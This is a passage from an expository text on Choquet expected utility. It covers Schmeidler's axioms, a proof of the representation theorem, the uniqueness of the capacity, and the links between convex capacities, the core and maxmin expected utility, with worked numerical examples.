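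Schmeidler's comonotonic independence axiom implies C-independence only when combined with the other axioms. The acts f and g in C-independence may rank the states in opposite ways, in which case comonotonic independence does not apply to them directly. We can still derive C-independence by replacing each act with its certainty equivalent.

1. Let f be indifferent to the constant act x, and g to the constant act y.
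2. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so f, x and h are pairwise comonotonic. Mixing f and x with h therefore keeps them indifferent: αf + (1−α)h ∼ αx + (1−α)h. (Schmeidler's axiom mentions only strict preference, but continuity and monotonicity extend it to this case.)
3. By the same argument, αg + (1−α)h ∼ αy + (1−α)h.
4. The acts x, y and h are all constant, so mixing with h does not change how x and y rank. It follows that it does not change how f and g rank either.

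Step 2 also explains why the axiom appears in different forms in different papers. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) compares an act only with constant acts, so it only needs to require that the act be comonotonic with h. Parker's *A Note on Comonotonic Additivity* proves that Schmeidler's axiom is equivalent to a seemingly weaker one that Alain Chateauneuf had used.

Mixing an act with a constant act shrinks the differences in its utility profile by the same factor and shifts the whole profile up or down. C-independence therefore makes the ranking of acts independent of the unit and origin of utility. If a bet with utilities 1 and 0 is worth 0.3, then one with utilities 11 and 10 must be worth 10.3. Someone who becomes more cautious about uncertainty when all possible results are bad violates C-independence, and so cannot be a CEU maximiser.

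With only two states, C-independence is enough to give CEU. An act with utility x in the first state and y in the second, where x ≥ y, is a sure y plus x − y units of a bet on the first state. Its value therefore has to be y + (x − y)·v(first state), which is the Choquet integral. With three or more states, comonotonic independence is stronger than C-independence.

Suppose two economists disagree about a central bank's next interest rate decision. One is certain the rate will change and thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. The other is certain it will stay the same. An investor trusts both economists equally and values each act at the lower of its two expected utilities. This rule is maxmin expected utility with two priors.

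| Act | Rise | No change | Fall | Expected utility, first economist | Expected utility, second economist | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 80 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| g | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| ½f + ½g | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both acts are at least as good after a rise as after no change, and at least as good after no change as after a fall, so f and g are comonotonic. Yet their mixture is worth 10 more than either. Raising every utility in f by 1 makes f worth 21 and strictly better than g. Mixing both acts half and half with this improved f leaves f at 21 but raises g to 30.5, which reverses the ranking and gives a strict violation. The investor satisfies weak order, continuity, monotonicity, nondegeneracy and C-independence, and violates only comonotonic independence. No capacity v can reproduce the original values. If a is v(rise) and b is v(rise or no change),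 then under CEU f is worth 60a + 20b, g is worth 40b, and their mixture is worth 30a + 30b, which is always the average of the other two.

### Where the restriction belongs

The usual argument for full independence, in which a wheel sometimes replaces a person's chosen act with h, assumes that the wheel stops before the state is resolved. The person then holds a single bet and has nothing left to hedge. In an Anscombe–Aumann mixture, the state is resolved first and the wheel stops afterwards. In the example with capacities of 0.3, the even mixture of f and g then offers a ½ chance of the prize in both states, so uncertainty about the state no longer matters. Defenders of full independence must also assume that the order of the two draws is irrelevant.

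That premise is plausible, since the chance of each result in each state is the same either way, but accepting it creates a difficulty for anyone who hedges. In the earlier example where the bet g has the smaller prize of 0.9, a person planning ahead chooses g over f because g will be mixed with f, and the mixture is worth 0.465. If the wheel stops first and leaves the choice in place, the person holds a bet worth 0.27 and would rather have f, worth 0.3, so they need some way to commit to the plan. Comonotonic independence confines this problem to acts that hedge one another, because mixing comonotonic acts never gives the person a reason to plan one choice and then want another.

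The value of hedging also depends on treating the wheel as part of the consequences. *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion* makes the randomising device part of the state space and gives a condition on preferences under which it is independent of everything else. Under this condition, CEU preferences that value mixing in Schmeidler's sense reduce to expected utility. The paper concludes that such preferences are unsuitable for settings that allow independent randomisation. This is a serious limitation because a real coin is part of the world, just as an urn is.

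*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* applies independence only to acts that hedge each other, in the sense that they never rank two states in the same strict order, and finds that the result is still SEU. Complementary bets show why. Suppose a bet on an event E is as good as a sure a, and a bet on its complement is as good as a sure b. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets gives a sure ½. The restricted axiom lets us replace the first bet in this mixture with a sure a, and then the second with a sure b, because constant acts always satisfy the restriction. The mixture is therefore also worth (a + b)/2, so a + b = 1. If someone's weights on an event and its complement sum to less than 1, their preferences must violate independence for acts that hedge each other.

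Comonotonic independence may still be too strong. Its rationale is that comonotonic acts cannot hedge one another, but the investor's acts are comonotonic and do. One does badly if the first economist is right and the other does badly if the second is, and their shared ranking of the states does not show this difference. Mark Machina's later urn examples exploit a related weakness. In Schmeidler's defence, anyone who knows how a person ranks lotteries can check whether two acts are comonotonic without knowing what the person believes, whereas recognizing the investor's hedge requires knowing about the two economists. This makes the axiom easy to apply but doesn't make it right, because comonotonic acts are sure to offer no hedge only if the person's beliefs already take the form of a capacity, which the axiom was supposed to establish.

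C-independence avoids this circle because a constant act provides no hedge, regardless of what the person believes. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preference. But C-independence is the weaker axiom, and with three or more states it allows many formulas besides the Choquet integral. To get maxmin expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler had to add uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of two acts the person is indifferent between is at least as good as either.

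## Proving the representation theorem

Schmeidler (1989) proved that the five axioms hold exactly when there are a nonconstant vNM utility u and a capacity v such that f ≿ g if and only if ∫ u(f) dv ≥ ∫ u(g) dv. The capacity is unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin.

Most of the work in the proof is deriving the formula from the axioms. We first turn the preference into a functional I, which assigns a number to each utility profile, and then prove that I is a Choquet integral. Schmeidler published the second step separately in 1986, as a theorem about functionals with no reference to preferences. It resembles the Riesz theorems of functional analysis, which represent linear functionals as ordinary integrals. According to Karni and colleagues, Schmeidler developed the non-additive integral independently and learned only later that Choquet had done so thirty years earlier.

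### From acts to numbers

We start with constant acts, to which comonotonic independence applies without restriction. Together with weak order and continuity, it gives a vNM utility u that ranks lotteries as ≿ does and satisfies

u(αP + (1−α)Q) = αu(P) + (1−α)u(Q)

for all lotteries P and Q and every weight α between 0 and 1.

This u cannot be constant. If it were, any two acts would give equally good lotteries in every state, so by monotonicity the decision maker would be indifferent between all acts, which nondegeneracy rules out. We can therefore choose the scale and origin of u so that one lottery has utility 1 and another has utility −1. Let K be the set of utilities that lotteries can have. Mixing two lotteries can produce any utility between theirs, so K is an interval that contains [−1, 1].

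By monotonicity, the person is indifferent between acts with the same utility profile, so we can rank profiles instead of acts. Every function that takes finitely many values, all in K, is the profile of some act, because for each value we can pick a lottery with that utility.

We need a certainty equivalent for each act f. Let P be the best lottery that f gives in any state and Q the worst. Monotonicity gives P ≿ f ≿ Q. If f ∼ P or f ∼ Q, that lottery is the certainty equivalent. Otherwise P ≻ f ≻ Q, and the mixture αP + (1−α)Q gets steadily better as α rises from 0 to 1. Let α* be the point above which the mixtures are better than f and below which they are not, and let M = α*P + (1−α*)Q.

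- If M were better than f, continuity applied to M ≻ f ≻ Q would give a mixture of M and Q that was still better than f. But it would have a weight on P below α*, which is impossible.
- If M were worse than f, continuity applied to P ≻ f ≻ M would give a mixture of P and M that was still worse than f. But it would have a weight on P above α*, which is also impossible.

Since ≿ is complete, M must be indifferent to f. We define I(φ) = u(M), where φ = u(f) is the profile of f. By transitivity, all lotteries indifferent to f are indifferent to one another and so have the same utility. I(φ) therefore does not depend on the choice of M. It also follows that f ≿ g exactly when I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g)).

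Gilboa and Schmeidler begin their proof for maxmin expected utility in the same way, because C-independence also amounts to full independence when all the acts are constant. The two proofs diverge at the step that applies I to mixtures of non-constant acts.

### From independence to additivity

The functional I inherits three properties from the preference.

- Constants: I(c) = c for every number c in K, because a constant act is its own certainty equivalent.
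- Monotonicity: if φ(s) ≥ ψ(s) in every state s, then I(φ) ≥ I(ψ).
- Comonotonic independence: if φ, ψ and χ are pairwise comonotonic and I(φ) > I(ψ), then I(αφ + (1−α)χ) > I(αψ + (1−α)χ) for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

To get the third property, choose acts f, g and h with the profiles φ, ψ and χ. These acts are pairwise comonotonic, and since u is linear in mixtures, the profile of αf + (1−α)h is αφ + (1−α)χ. A corollary in Schmeidler's 1986 paper establishes that every functional with these three properties is a Choquet integral. Its proof rests on a lemma: if φ and ψ are comonotonic, then

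I(αφ + (1−α)ψ) = αI(φ) + (1−α)I(ψ).

Write x for I(φ) and y for I(ψ), and take a small number ε > 0. The constant x + ε has a higher value than φ, and the constant y + ε has a higher value than ψ. Replacing first ψ and then φ by these constants gives

I(αφ + (1−α)ψ) < I(αφ + (1−α)(y+ε)) < I(α(x+ε) + (1−α)(y+ε)) = αx + (1−α)y + ε.

For the first inequality, we compare ψ with a constant and mix both with φ. Only this step requires φ and ψ to be comonotonic. For the second, we compare φ with a constant and mix both with another constant. Since ε can be as small as we like, the value of the mixture is at most αx + (1−α)y. Using x − ε and y − ε instead reverses both inequalities, so the value is also at least αx + (1−α)y, which proves the lemma.

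If x is the highest utility in K, then x + ε lies outside K. But in that case φ never exceeds x, so by monotonicity we can replace φ by x, and the argument still works. The same applies at the lower end of K, and to y.

For example, suppose the untested coin has v(heads) = v(tails) = 0.4. A profile with utilities (1, 0) has value 0.4, and one with utilities (0.8, 0.2) has value 0.44. With ε = 0.01, the argument puts the value of their half-and-half mixture between 0.41 and 0.43. With ε = 0.001, the range is 0.419 to 0.421. The mixture's value must be 0.42, because no other number is in the range for every positive ε.

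Both comparisons in the proof are between a profile and a constant, so it is enough to use the version of the axiom in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, which compares acts only with constant acts.

So far, I covers only profiles with values in K, and K may be a short interval. Taking ψ = 0 in the lemma gives I(αφ) = αI(φ), which tells us how to extend I. For any function φ with finitely many values, choose a number λ > 0 small enough that the values of λφ lie in K, and set

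I(φ) = I(λφ)/λ.

If K runs from −1 to 1, for example, we can value a profile with utilities of 20, 50 and 80 by dividing it by 100, applying I, and multiplying the result by 100. A different λ gives the same answer, because shrinking a profile within K shrinks its value in the same proportion. The extended functional is still monotone, and for comonotonic φ and ψ the lemma gives

I(φ + ψ) = 2·I(½φ + ½ψ) = I(φ) + I(ψ).

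*Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states the main theorem of the 1986 paper: a functional on bounded measurable functions is the Choquet integral for some capacity if and only if it is monotone, additive on comonotonic functions, and normalised so that I(1) = 1. Positive homogeneity follows from these conditions. Every function is comonotonic with itself, so additivity gives I(2φ) = 2I(φ), and the same reasoning covers all positive rational multiples. Monotonicity then extends the result to irrational multiples.

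### Building the integral in layers

Define v(E) = I(1_E) for every event E. Then v(∅) = I(0) = 0 and v(S) = I(1) = 1, and monotonicity implies that v(E) ≤ v(F) whenever E ⊆ F, so v is a capacity. We still have to prove that the values of bets determine the values of all other profiles.

We do this by cutting a profile into horizontal layers, starting with the lowest. Suppose an act in Ellsberg's urn has utility 20 on red, 50 on yellow and 80 on green, and the capacity is the one from the earlier examples, with v(G) = 1/6 and v(Y∪G) = 2/3. The lowest layer is 20 in every state. Removing it leaves 0 on red, 30 on yellow and 60 on green. The next layer is 30 on yellow and green, and removing it leaves a last layer of 30 on green alone.

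| Layer | Red | Yellow | Green | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on every colour | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20·1 = 20 |
| 30 on yellow or green | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30·(2/3) = 20 |
| 30 on green | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30·(1/6) = 5 |
| Whole profile | 20 | 50 | 80 | 45 |

We can add the values in the last column because each layer is comonotonic with everything above it. The second layer, for example, is constant on yellow and green, and both it and the remainder are zero on red.

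The general proof is by induction on the number of positive levels. Let ψ be a nonnegative function with positive levels y₁ > y₂ > … > yₘ on the events A₁, …, Aₘ, and set yₘ₊₁ = 0. We want to prove that

I(ψ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁) · v(A₁∪…∪Aᵢ).

If there are no positive levels, both sides are zero. Suppose the formula holds for functions with m − 1 positive levels. Let E be the event A₁∪…∪Aₘ, on which ψ is positive, and remove the lowest positive step:

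ψ = yₘ·1_E + ψ′.

The remainder ψ′ equals yᵢ − yₘ on each Aᵢ and 0 elsewhere, so it has only m − 1 positive levels. It is comonotonic with 1_E, so

I(ψ) = yₘ·v(E) + I(ψ′).

By the induction hypothesis, the formula holds for ψ′. Subtracting yₘ from every level leaves the gaps between levels unchanged, so I(ψ′) gives the first m − 1 terms of the sum, and yₘ·v(E) is the last. If a profile has negative values, we subtract its lowest value and apply the formula to the remainder. That value is a constant, and constants are comonotonic with every profile, so adding it back gives the Choquet integral of the original profile. Since every act in Schmeidler's theorem takes only finitely many values, this completes the proof that the axioms imply the formula.

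The induction needs additivity only for pairs like 1_E and ψ′, where in every state either the first function is at its highest value or the second is at its lowest. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* calls such pairs "maxmin related" and notes that B. Anger used the idea in 1977, nine years before Schmeidler, to give a more general characterisation of the Choquet integral. Parker proves that, for monotone and positively homogeneous functionals, additivity when adding a layer beneath a nonnegative function in this way implies additivity for all comonotonic functions. This is why Chateauneuf's apparently weaker axiom is as strong as Schmeidler's. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *A simple axiomatization and constructive representation proof for choquet expected utility*, chose axioms that allow a direct, constructive proof.

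C-independence is not enough for the induction, because it lets us remove a constant from every state but not a layer that covers only some states. The investor with two economists shows the problem. One economist gives a rise and a fall probability ½ each, and the other is certain of no change. The investor's act f, with utility 80 after a rise, 20 after no change and 0 after a fall, is worth 20. In layers, f is 20 on "rise or no change" plus 60 on "rise". The lower of the two economists' probabilities is ½ for the first event and 0 for the second, so the layers are worth 20·½ + 60·0 = 10. The layers are worth less than f because the first economist gives the lower probability to "rise or no change", while the second gives the lower probability to "rise".

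Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore finish their proof differently, without needing to define a capacity. Uncertainty aversion gives them the inequality I(φ + ψ) ≥ I(φ) + I(ψ) for all profiles φ and ψ. For each profile φ with I(φ) > 0, they use a theorem about separating convex sets to find an additive probability under which the expected value of φ equals I(φ) and the expected value of every other profile ψ is at least I(ψ). These probabilities generate a closed convex set of priors, and I(φ) is the lowest expected value of φ over that set.

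### Profiles with infinitely many values

Schmeidler's 1986 theorem covers all bounded measurable functions, including those with infinitely many values. Given such a function φ, let φₙ be the function we get by rounding every value of φ down to a multiple of 1/n. Then φₙ has finitely many values, and φₙ ≤ φ ≤ φₙ + 1/n. By monotonicity and additivity for constants,

I(φₙ) ≤ I(φ) ≤ I(φₙ) + 1/n.

The Choquet integral also has these properties and agrees with I on φₙ, so ∫ φ dv lies between the same two bounds. I(φ) and ∫ φ dv therefore differ by at most 1/n for every n, so they are equal. We don't need to assume that I is continuous.

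For example, suppose a wheel of unknown bias stops at a point s between 0 and 1, and an act then yields utility s. Let the capacity of an event be the square of its length. The event "utility at least t" has length 1 − t, so the act's value is ∫₀¹ (1−t)² dt = 1/3. Rounding the utilities down to tenths gives a lower bound of 0.285, and adding a tenth to each rounded utility gives an upper bound of 0.385. With hundredths, the bounds are 0.328 and 0.338.

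The same bounds extend a preference from acts with finitely many values to all bounded acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove for maxmin expected utility that exactly one such extension satisfies their axioms. Their argument relies on monotonicity and on the effect of adding constants, and both carry over to CEU. Two comonotonic profiles remain comonotonic when rounded down, so the extended preference satisfies comonotonic independence.

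Parker warns that with infinitely many states, the sum of two measurable functions may not be measurable if the family of events is closed under finite unions but not under countable ones. I(φ + ψ) is then undefined. One can assume closure under countable unions, as Parker does, or use Greco's weaker definition of measurability, under which sums of comonotonic measurable functions are measurable.

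### The converse

Going from the formula back to the axioms is easier. Suppose V(f) = ∫ u(f) dv represents ≿, with u nonconstant. Weak order holds because V ranks acts by real numbers, and nondegeneracy holds because some lottery has a higher utility than another. The preference is monotone because the integral is monotone.

For continuity, suppose f ≻ g ≻ h. As α approaches 1, the profile of αf + (1−α)h approaches that of f uniformly across states. The integrals of two profiles differ by at most the largest gap between the profiles in any state, so V(αf + (1−α)h) approaches V(f) and exceeds V(g) for α close enough to 1. Similarly, it is below V(g) for α close enough to 0.

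For comonotonic independence, suppose f ≻ g and the three acts f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic. By the additivity of the Choquet integral for comonotonic functions,

V(αf + (1−α)h) − V(αg + (1−α)h) = α·[V(f) − V(g)] > 0.

This calculation requires only that h be comonotonic with f and with g, so f and g may rank the states in opposite ways. We can therefore drop the requirement that f and g be comonotonic with each other, as *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* notes. Every preference that satisfies Schmeidler's five axioms also satisfies this version of the axiom, even though it looks stronger.

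### Why the capacity is unique

Suppose that u with v, and u′ with v′, both represent the same preference. On constant acts, u and u′ are vNM utilities for the same ranking of lotteries, so u′ = au + b for some a > 0. Changing the scale and origin of utility does not affect how a Choquet integral ranks acts, so we may assume that u′ = u and that there are lotteries P and Q with u(P) = 1 and u(Q) = 0. For any event E, the act that gives P if E occurs and Q otherwise has a certainty equivalent of the form pP + (1−p)Q, whose utility is p. Both representations must assign the act this utility, so v(E) = p = v′(E), and hence v = v′.

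The argument also shows how to measure v. The value v(E) is the known chance of winning a prize that the person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if E happens. In the example with Ellsberg's urn, v(Y) = 1/6 means that the person is indifferent between a bet on yellow and a bet on 15 marked balls out of 90. The theory requires v(E) to be the same whatever the prize, so varying the prize is one way to test it. Unlike an additive probability, a capacity has to be measured event by event. With n states, there are 2ⁿ − 2 events apart from ∅ and S, so ten states require 1,022 measurements, while an additive probability would require only nine.

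Uniqueness depends on nondegeneracy, so Gilboa (1989), in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, states Schmeidler's theorem in two parts. The first four axioms are enough for a representation, and adding nondegeneracy gives uniqueness.

Because the capacity in the representation is unique, comparisons between capacities don't depend on which representation we choose. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) derives two complete rankings from one preference and applies Schmeidler's theorem to each, which gives two capacities and a common utility. It then shows that every act's Choquet integral under the first capacity is at most its integral under the second. If some act had a higher integral under the first, we could pick a sure utility level strictly between the two integrals. The first ranking would then prefer the act to the sure level while the second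 would prefer the sure level to the act, which the construction of the rankings rules out.

### Subjective expected utility as a special case

If we assume full independence, the proof of the lemma works for any two profiles, because its first inequality no longer needs φ and ψ to be comonotonic. The functional I is then additive everywhere. For disjoint events E and F, the functions 1_E and 1_F sum to 1_{E∪F}, so

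v(E∪F) = I(1_E + 1_F) = v(E) + v(F).

The capacity is therefore an additive probability and the Choquet integral is the ordinary expected value, which proves the Anscombe–Aumann theorem. The probability is additive for finitely many disjoint events, but countable additivity requires a further axiom.

Schmeidler's theorem also gives a quick way to see why independence for acts that hedge each other is enough for SEU. Suppose we know only that a monotone, normalised functional I is additive for two functions that never rank a pair of states in the same strict order. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* first applies this to φ and −φ, which sum to zero, and gets I(−φ) = −I(φ). If φ and ψ are comonotonic, then φ + ψ and −ψ never rank two states in the same strict order, and they sum to φ. It follows that

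I(φ) = I(φ + ψ) − I(ψ),

which is comonotonic additivity. By Schmeidler's theorem, I is therefore a Choquet integral. The indicators of two disjoint events also never rank two states in the same strict order, so I is additive for them and v must be an additive probability.

### When the capacity measures belief

The proof does not require the states to be uncertain. In *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, the states are periods, and an act is a plan that determines a person's payoff in each period. Suppose there are four periods with a high payoff H or a low payoff L in each, and the person dislikes change. They are indifferent between HHLL and LLHH, and prefer both to HLHL and LHLH. No additive weights fit this preference, because preferring HHLL to HLHL requires period 2 to have more weight than period 3, and preferring LLHH to LHLH requires the reverse. A capacity does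 fit, but its value for a set of periods measures how much the person values having high payoffs in those periods together, rather than belief.

Even when the states are uncertain, v measures belief only if utility does not vary with the state, as with the additive probability in SEU. Suppose that John, the smoker considering insurance, thinks he is as likely as not to develop heart disease, but that every gain matters twice as much to him if he is ill. If an act has utility x when he is ill and y when he is healthy, measured on the scale that u provides for lotteries, he ranks it by ½·2x + ½·y. Dividing by 1.5 gives the same ranking:

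V(x, y) = (2/3)x + (1/3)y.

The theorem therefore assigns illness a capacity of 2/3, although John believes its probability is 1/2. He satisfies all five axioms, which require him to rank lotteries the same way in both states but allow the difference between two lotteries to matter more in one state than in the other.

A non-additive capacity leaves less freedom than SEU to trade probability for utility in this way. For the untested coin with v(heads) = v(tails) = 0.4, the indifference curves have a kink where the two utilities are equal. If we halve the utility on heads before applying a Choquet integral, any kink lies where the original utility on heads is twice that on tails, whatever capacity we choose. So only one relative scale for the two states is compatible with a Choquet integral. But this tells us what the person believes only if we already know that they apply a Choquet integral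 to their true utilities, and their choices between acts cannot establish that.

Schmeidler had worked on separating the two before he published CEU. Karni and colleagues describe a 1983 model for additive probabilities, by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind, in which a person ranks both ordinary acts and hypothetical lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state. For example, a lottery might offer a 30% chance of being ill with €100 and a 70% chance of being healthy with €50. Since the lottery fixes the chance of each state, the person's ranking shows how much money matters to them in each one, and their choices between acts can then reveal their beliefs. The 1983 model used only hypothetical lotteries with one fixed distribution over the states, and the probabilities it gave depended on which distribution the modeller had picked. An earlier version by Karni and Schmeidler, unpublished until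 2016, allowed every distribution and identifies a unique probability. But it relies on preferences between options that nobody can offer, since no one can choose John's chance of heart disease for him.

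## Uncertainty aversion, convex capacities and the core

The five axioms allow every capacity, including those of people who enjoy betting at unknown odds. To describe people who dislike it, Schmeidler introduced a further axiom, *uncertainty aversion*:

if f ∼ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≿ f for every weight α strictly between 0 and 1.

With the running capacity for Ellsberg's urn, a bet on yellow and a bet on green are worth 1/6 each. Their half-and-half mixture offers a 50% chance of the prize if the ball is yellow or green, so it is worth ½·v(Y∪G) = 1/3. The axiom requires only that the mixture be no worse than either bet.

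For a CEU preference with capacity v, three conditions are equivalent.

- Uncertainty aversion: the preference satisfies the axiom.
- Convexity: v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E∪F) + v(E∩F) for all events E and F.
- The core formula: the *core* of v, which contains every additive probability p with p(E) ≥ v(E) for all events E, is not empty, and every utility profile φ satisfies

∫ φ dv = min { ∫ φ dp : p ∈ core(v) }.

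A CEU maximiser who satisfies the axiom therefore behaves like someone who considers a set of probabilities and judges each act by the one least favourable to it. The mathematical part of this result, the link between convexity and the core, is Proposition 3 of Schmeidler's 1986 paper.

With finitely many states, convexity means that adding a state s to an event raises the capacity by at least as much when the event is larger. In CEU, that increase is the weight s receives when the states already in the event rank above it. So under a convex capacity, a state's weight never falls when more states rank above it. Under the capacity in the running example, green has more weight when yellow ranks above it.

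### Proving the equivalence

Write I(φ) for ∫ φ dv. Suppose the axiom holds, and take two profiles with I(φ) = I(ψ). By positive homogeneity, we can shrink both until they are the profiles of two acts, which are then indifferent. The axiom gives I(½φ + ½ψ) ≥ ½I(φ) + ½I(ψ), and doubling both sides gives

I(φ + ψ) ≥ I(φ) + I(ψ).

If I(φ) is larger than I(ψ), we add the constant c = I(φ) − I(ψ) to ψ. Then I(ψ + c) = I(φ), so the inequality holds for φ and ψ + c, and subtracting c from both sides gives the inequality for φ and ψ. Gilboa and Schmeidler take the same step in their proof for maxmin expected utility.

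Convexity follows by applying the inequality to bets. For any events E and F, 1_E + 1_F = 1_{E∪F} + 1_{E∩F}, because both sides count how many of the two events contain a given state. Since E∩F lies inside E∪F, the two functions on the right are comonotonic, and so

v(E) + v(F) ≤ I(1_E + 1_F) = v(E∪F) + v(E∩F).

Next we derive the core formula from convexity. For any capacity v, convex or not, every p in the core satisfies ∫ φ dp ≥ ∫ φ dv, because p gives each event "φ is at least t" a probability no lower than its capacity, and integrating over t preserves the inequality. We still need a p in the core that gives equality. When there are finitely many states, we list them as s₁, …, sₙ from best to worst under φ and define p(sᵢ) = v({s₁, …, sᵢ}) − v({s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁}). We already know that the expected value of φ under this p equals the Choquet integral of φ, so we only need to show that p is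 in the core.

Schmeidler took this step from the theory of cooperative games, where the states are players, an event is a coalition, and v(E) is what coalition E can earn on its own. A division of the total is in the core if no coalition can do better by leaving. When v is convex, a player adds more to a larger coalition. Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the core of such a game has an especially regular structure. In particular, if players join one at a time and each takes what they add, the resulting division is in the core.

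To prove this for our p, take a nonempty event E. Let sᵢ be the last state on the list that belongs to E, and let A = {s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁}. Then E∪A is {s₁, …, sᵢ}, and E∩A is E without sᵢ. Convexity, applied to E and A, gives

v(E) − v(E∖{sᵢ}) ≤ v({s₁, …, sᵢ}) − v({s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁}) = p(sᵢ).

If we remove the remaining states of E in the same way, from last to first, and add up the inequalities, we get v(E) ≤ p(E). So p is in the core, and the core formula holds.

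With infinitely many states, the argument works on any finite partition of the states that is fine enough to describe φ. It yields a probability p that gives φ the right expected value and satisfies p(E) ≥ v(E) for every event E built from the partition. Any finite number of partitions have a common refinement, so one probability can satisfy the conditions for all of them. Since the set of finitely additive probabilities is compact, some probability satisfies the conditions for every partition at once.

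The core formula in turn implies the uncertainty aversion axiom. If f ∼ g, then every p in the core gives both acts, and hence their mixture, an expected utility of at least I(u(f)). The mixture's lowest expected utility over the core is therefore at least I(u(f)).

We can check the formula on the capacity from the running example. Every p in its core has p(R) ≥ 1/3 and p(Y∪G) ≥ 2/3, so p(R) is exactly 1/3. Yellow and green must each have probability at least 1/6, so p(Y) lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The other constraints are redundant. An act with utility 50 on red, 100 on yellow and 0 on green has expected utility 50/3 + 100·p(Y), which is lowest at p(Y) = 1/6. The minimum is 33.3, the same as the Choquet integral.

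The two ends of this core are the two sets of weights that the capacity can produce. Three of the six possible rankings of the colours produce each set, and averaging the weights over all six rankings gives every colour a weight of 1/3. In game theory this average is called the Shapley value. Shapley showed that when the game is convex, it is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points.

Wakker proved that a CEU preference satisfies his pessimism-independence axiom exactly when v is convex. That axiom can therefore replace both comonotonic independence and uncertainty aversion.

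### Maxmin expected utility and its overlap with CEU

Maxmin expected utility starts from the set of probabilities instead of deriving it from a capacity. Its formula is

V(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dp : p ∈ C },

where C is any nonempty, closed and convex set of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, the formula is Abraham Wald's minimax criterion from 1950.

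A CEU preference with a convex capacity is a maxmin preference whose set of priors is the capacity's core. No other preferences belong to both models. Every maxmin preference satisfies uncertainty aversion, so if it also has a CEU representation, the capacity must be convex. The set of priors C is unique, so it must be the whole core.

Some CEU preferences fall outside the maxmin model. The earlier capacity, with v(R) = 1/3, v(Y) = v(G) = 1/2 and v(Y∪G) = 2/3, gives one example. The bets on yellow and green are each worth 1/2, but their half-and-half mixture is worth only 1/3, which violates uncertainty aversion.

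Maxmin preferences can also fall outside CEU, as those of the investor with two economists do. In another example, with priors closer together, C contains the probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) on three states, and everything on the line segment between them. The profile (2, 1, 0) has expected utility 1 under both, so its maxmin value is 1. A capacity representing this preference would have to equal the *lower envelope* of C, which gives each event its lowest probability in C, because that is the maxmin value of a bet on the event. The lower envelope gives 1/3 to the first state and 1/2 to the first two together, so the Choquet integral of (2, 1, 0) is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, not 1. Comonotonic additivity fails because (2, 1, 0) is the sum of the comonotonic profiles (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which have maxmin values of 1/3 and 1/2.

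This lower envelope is convex, but its core is larger than C. For example, the core contains (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), under which the profile has an expected utility of 5/6. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that a lower envelope need not even be convex. One example is an urn that Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, takes from Jiankang Zhang. The urn holds 100 red, blue, green and white balls, and we know only that the red and blue balls total 50, as do the green and blue balls. So there are as many white balls as blue ones, and as many red as green.

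The lowest possible share is 1/2 for "blue or red", 1/2 for "blue or green" and 0 for blue. For "blue, red or green" it is also 1/2, because the urn might hold 50 blue and 50 white balls. Convexity would require 1/2 + 1/2 ≤ 1/2 + 0, which is false. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on "blue or red" and "blue or green" wins with a chance of 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so someone who applies maxmin to the possible compositions values it at 1/2. A CEU maximiser whose capacity is the lower envelope values it at ½·½ + ½·0 = 1/4. The capacity records the lowest share for each event separately, so it does not reflect the fact that fewer blue balls means more red and green ones.

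For the same reason, bets alone cannot identify a set of priors. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, give two different maxmin preferences that agree on every bet. The smaller set of priors belongs to the investor with two economists, one of whom thinks a rise and a fall in the interest rate equally likely while the other is certain of no change. The larger set adds a third economist, who thinks a rise and no change equally likely. This addition leaves the value of every bet on an event unchanged, but it lowers from 20 to 10 the value of an act with utility 0 after a rise, 20 after no change and 80 after a fall.

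*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* extends the core formula to people whose caution depends on how good the possible results are, by giving each utility level its own capacity. If a local form of uncertainty aversion holds at every level, these capacities are convex. An act's value is then the utility level *u* at which the act's lowest expected utility over the core of that level's capacity equals *u*.

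### Does the axiom capture aversion to ambiguity?

Economists widely adopted convexity as the definition of ambiguity aversion, but Epstein objected that convexity has little to do with the choices Ellsberg described. The first capacity below is Epstein's. The second is from Ghirardato and Marinacci and is very close to another of Epstein's examples.

| Event | Epstein's convex capacity | A non-convex capacity |
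|---|---|---|
| R | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Y, and likewise G | 1/6 | 7/24 |
| R∪Y, and likewise R∪G | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y∪G | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A person with the convex capacity satisfies uncertainty aversion but would rather bet on yellow than on red, and on "red or yellow" than on "yellow or green", choosing the bet with unknown odds both times. The person with the non-convex capacity makes Ellsberg's usual choices but violates convexity, since v(R) + v(Y) = 15/24 exceeds v(R∪Y) = 12/24.

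Both papers replace the axiom with a comparison between people, modelled on Menahem Yaari's treatment of risk aversion. They define when one person is more uncertainty averse than another, choose a class of neutral people, and call someone averse if they are more averse than some neutral person. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) also treats this as the behavioural definition, on the ground that ambiguity aversion should make sense for preferences whatever formula represents them. It is difficult to decide what to count as free of uncertainty, and the two papers differ on this.

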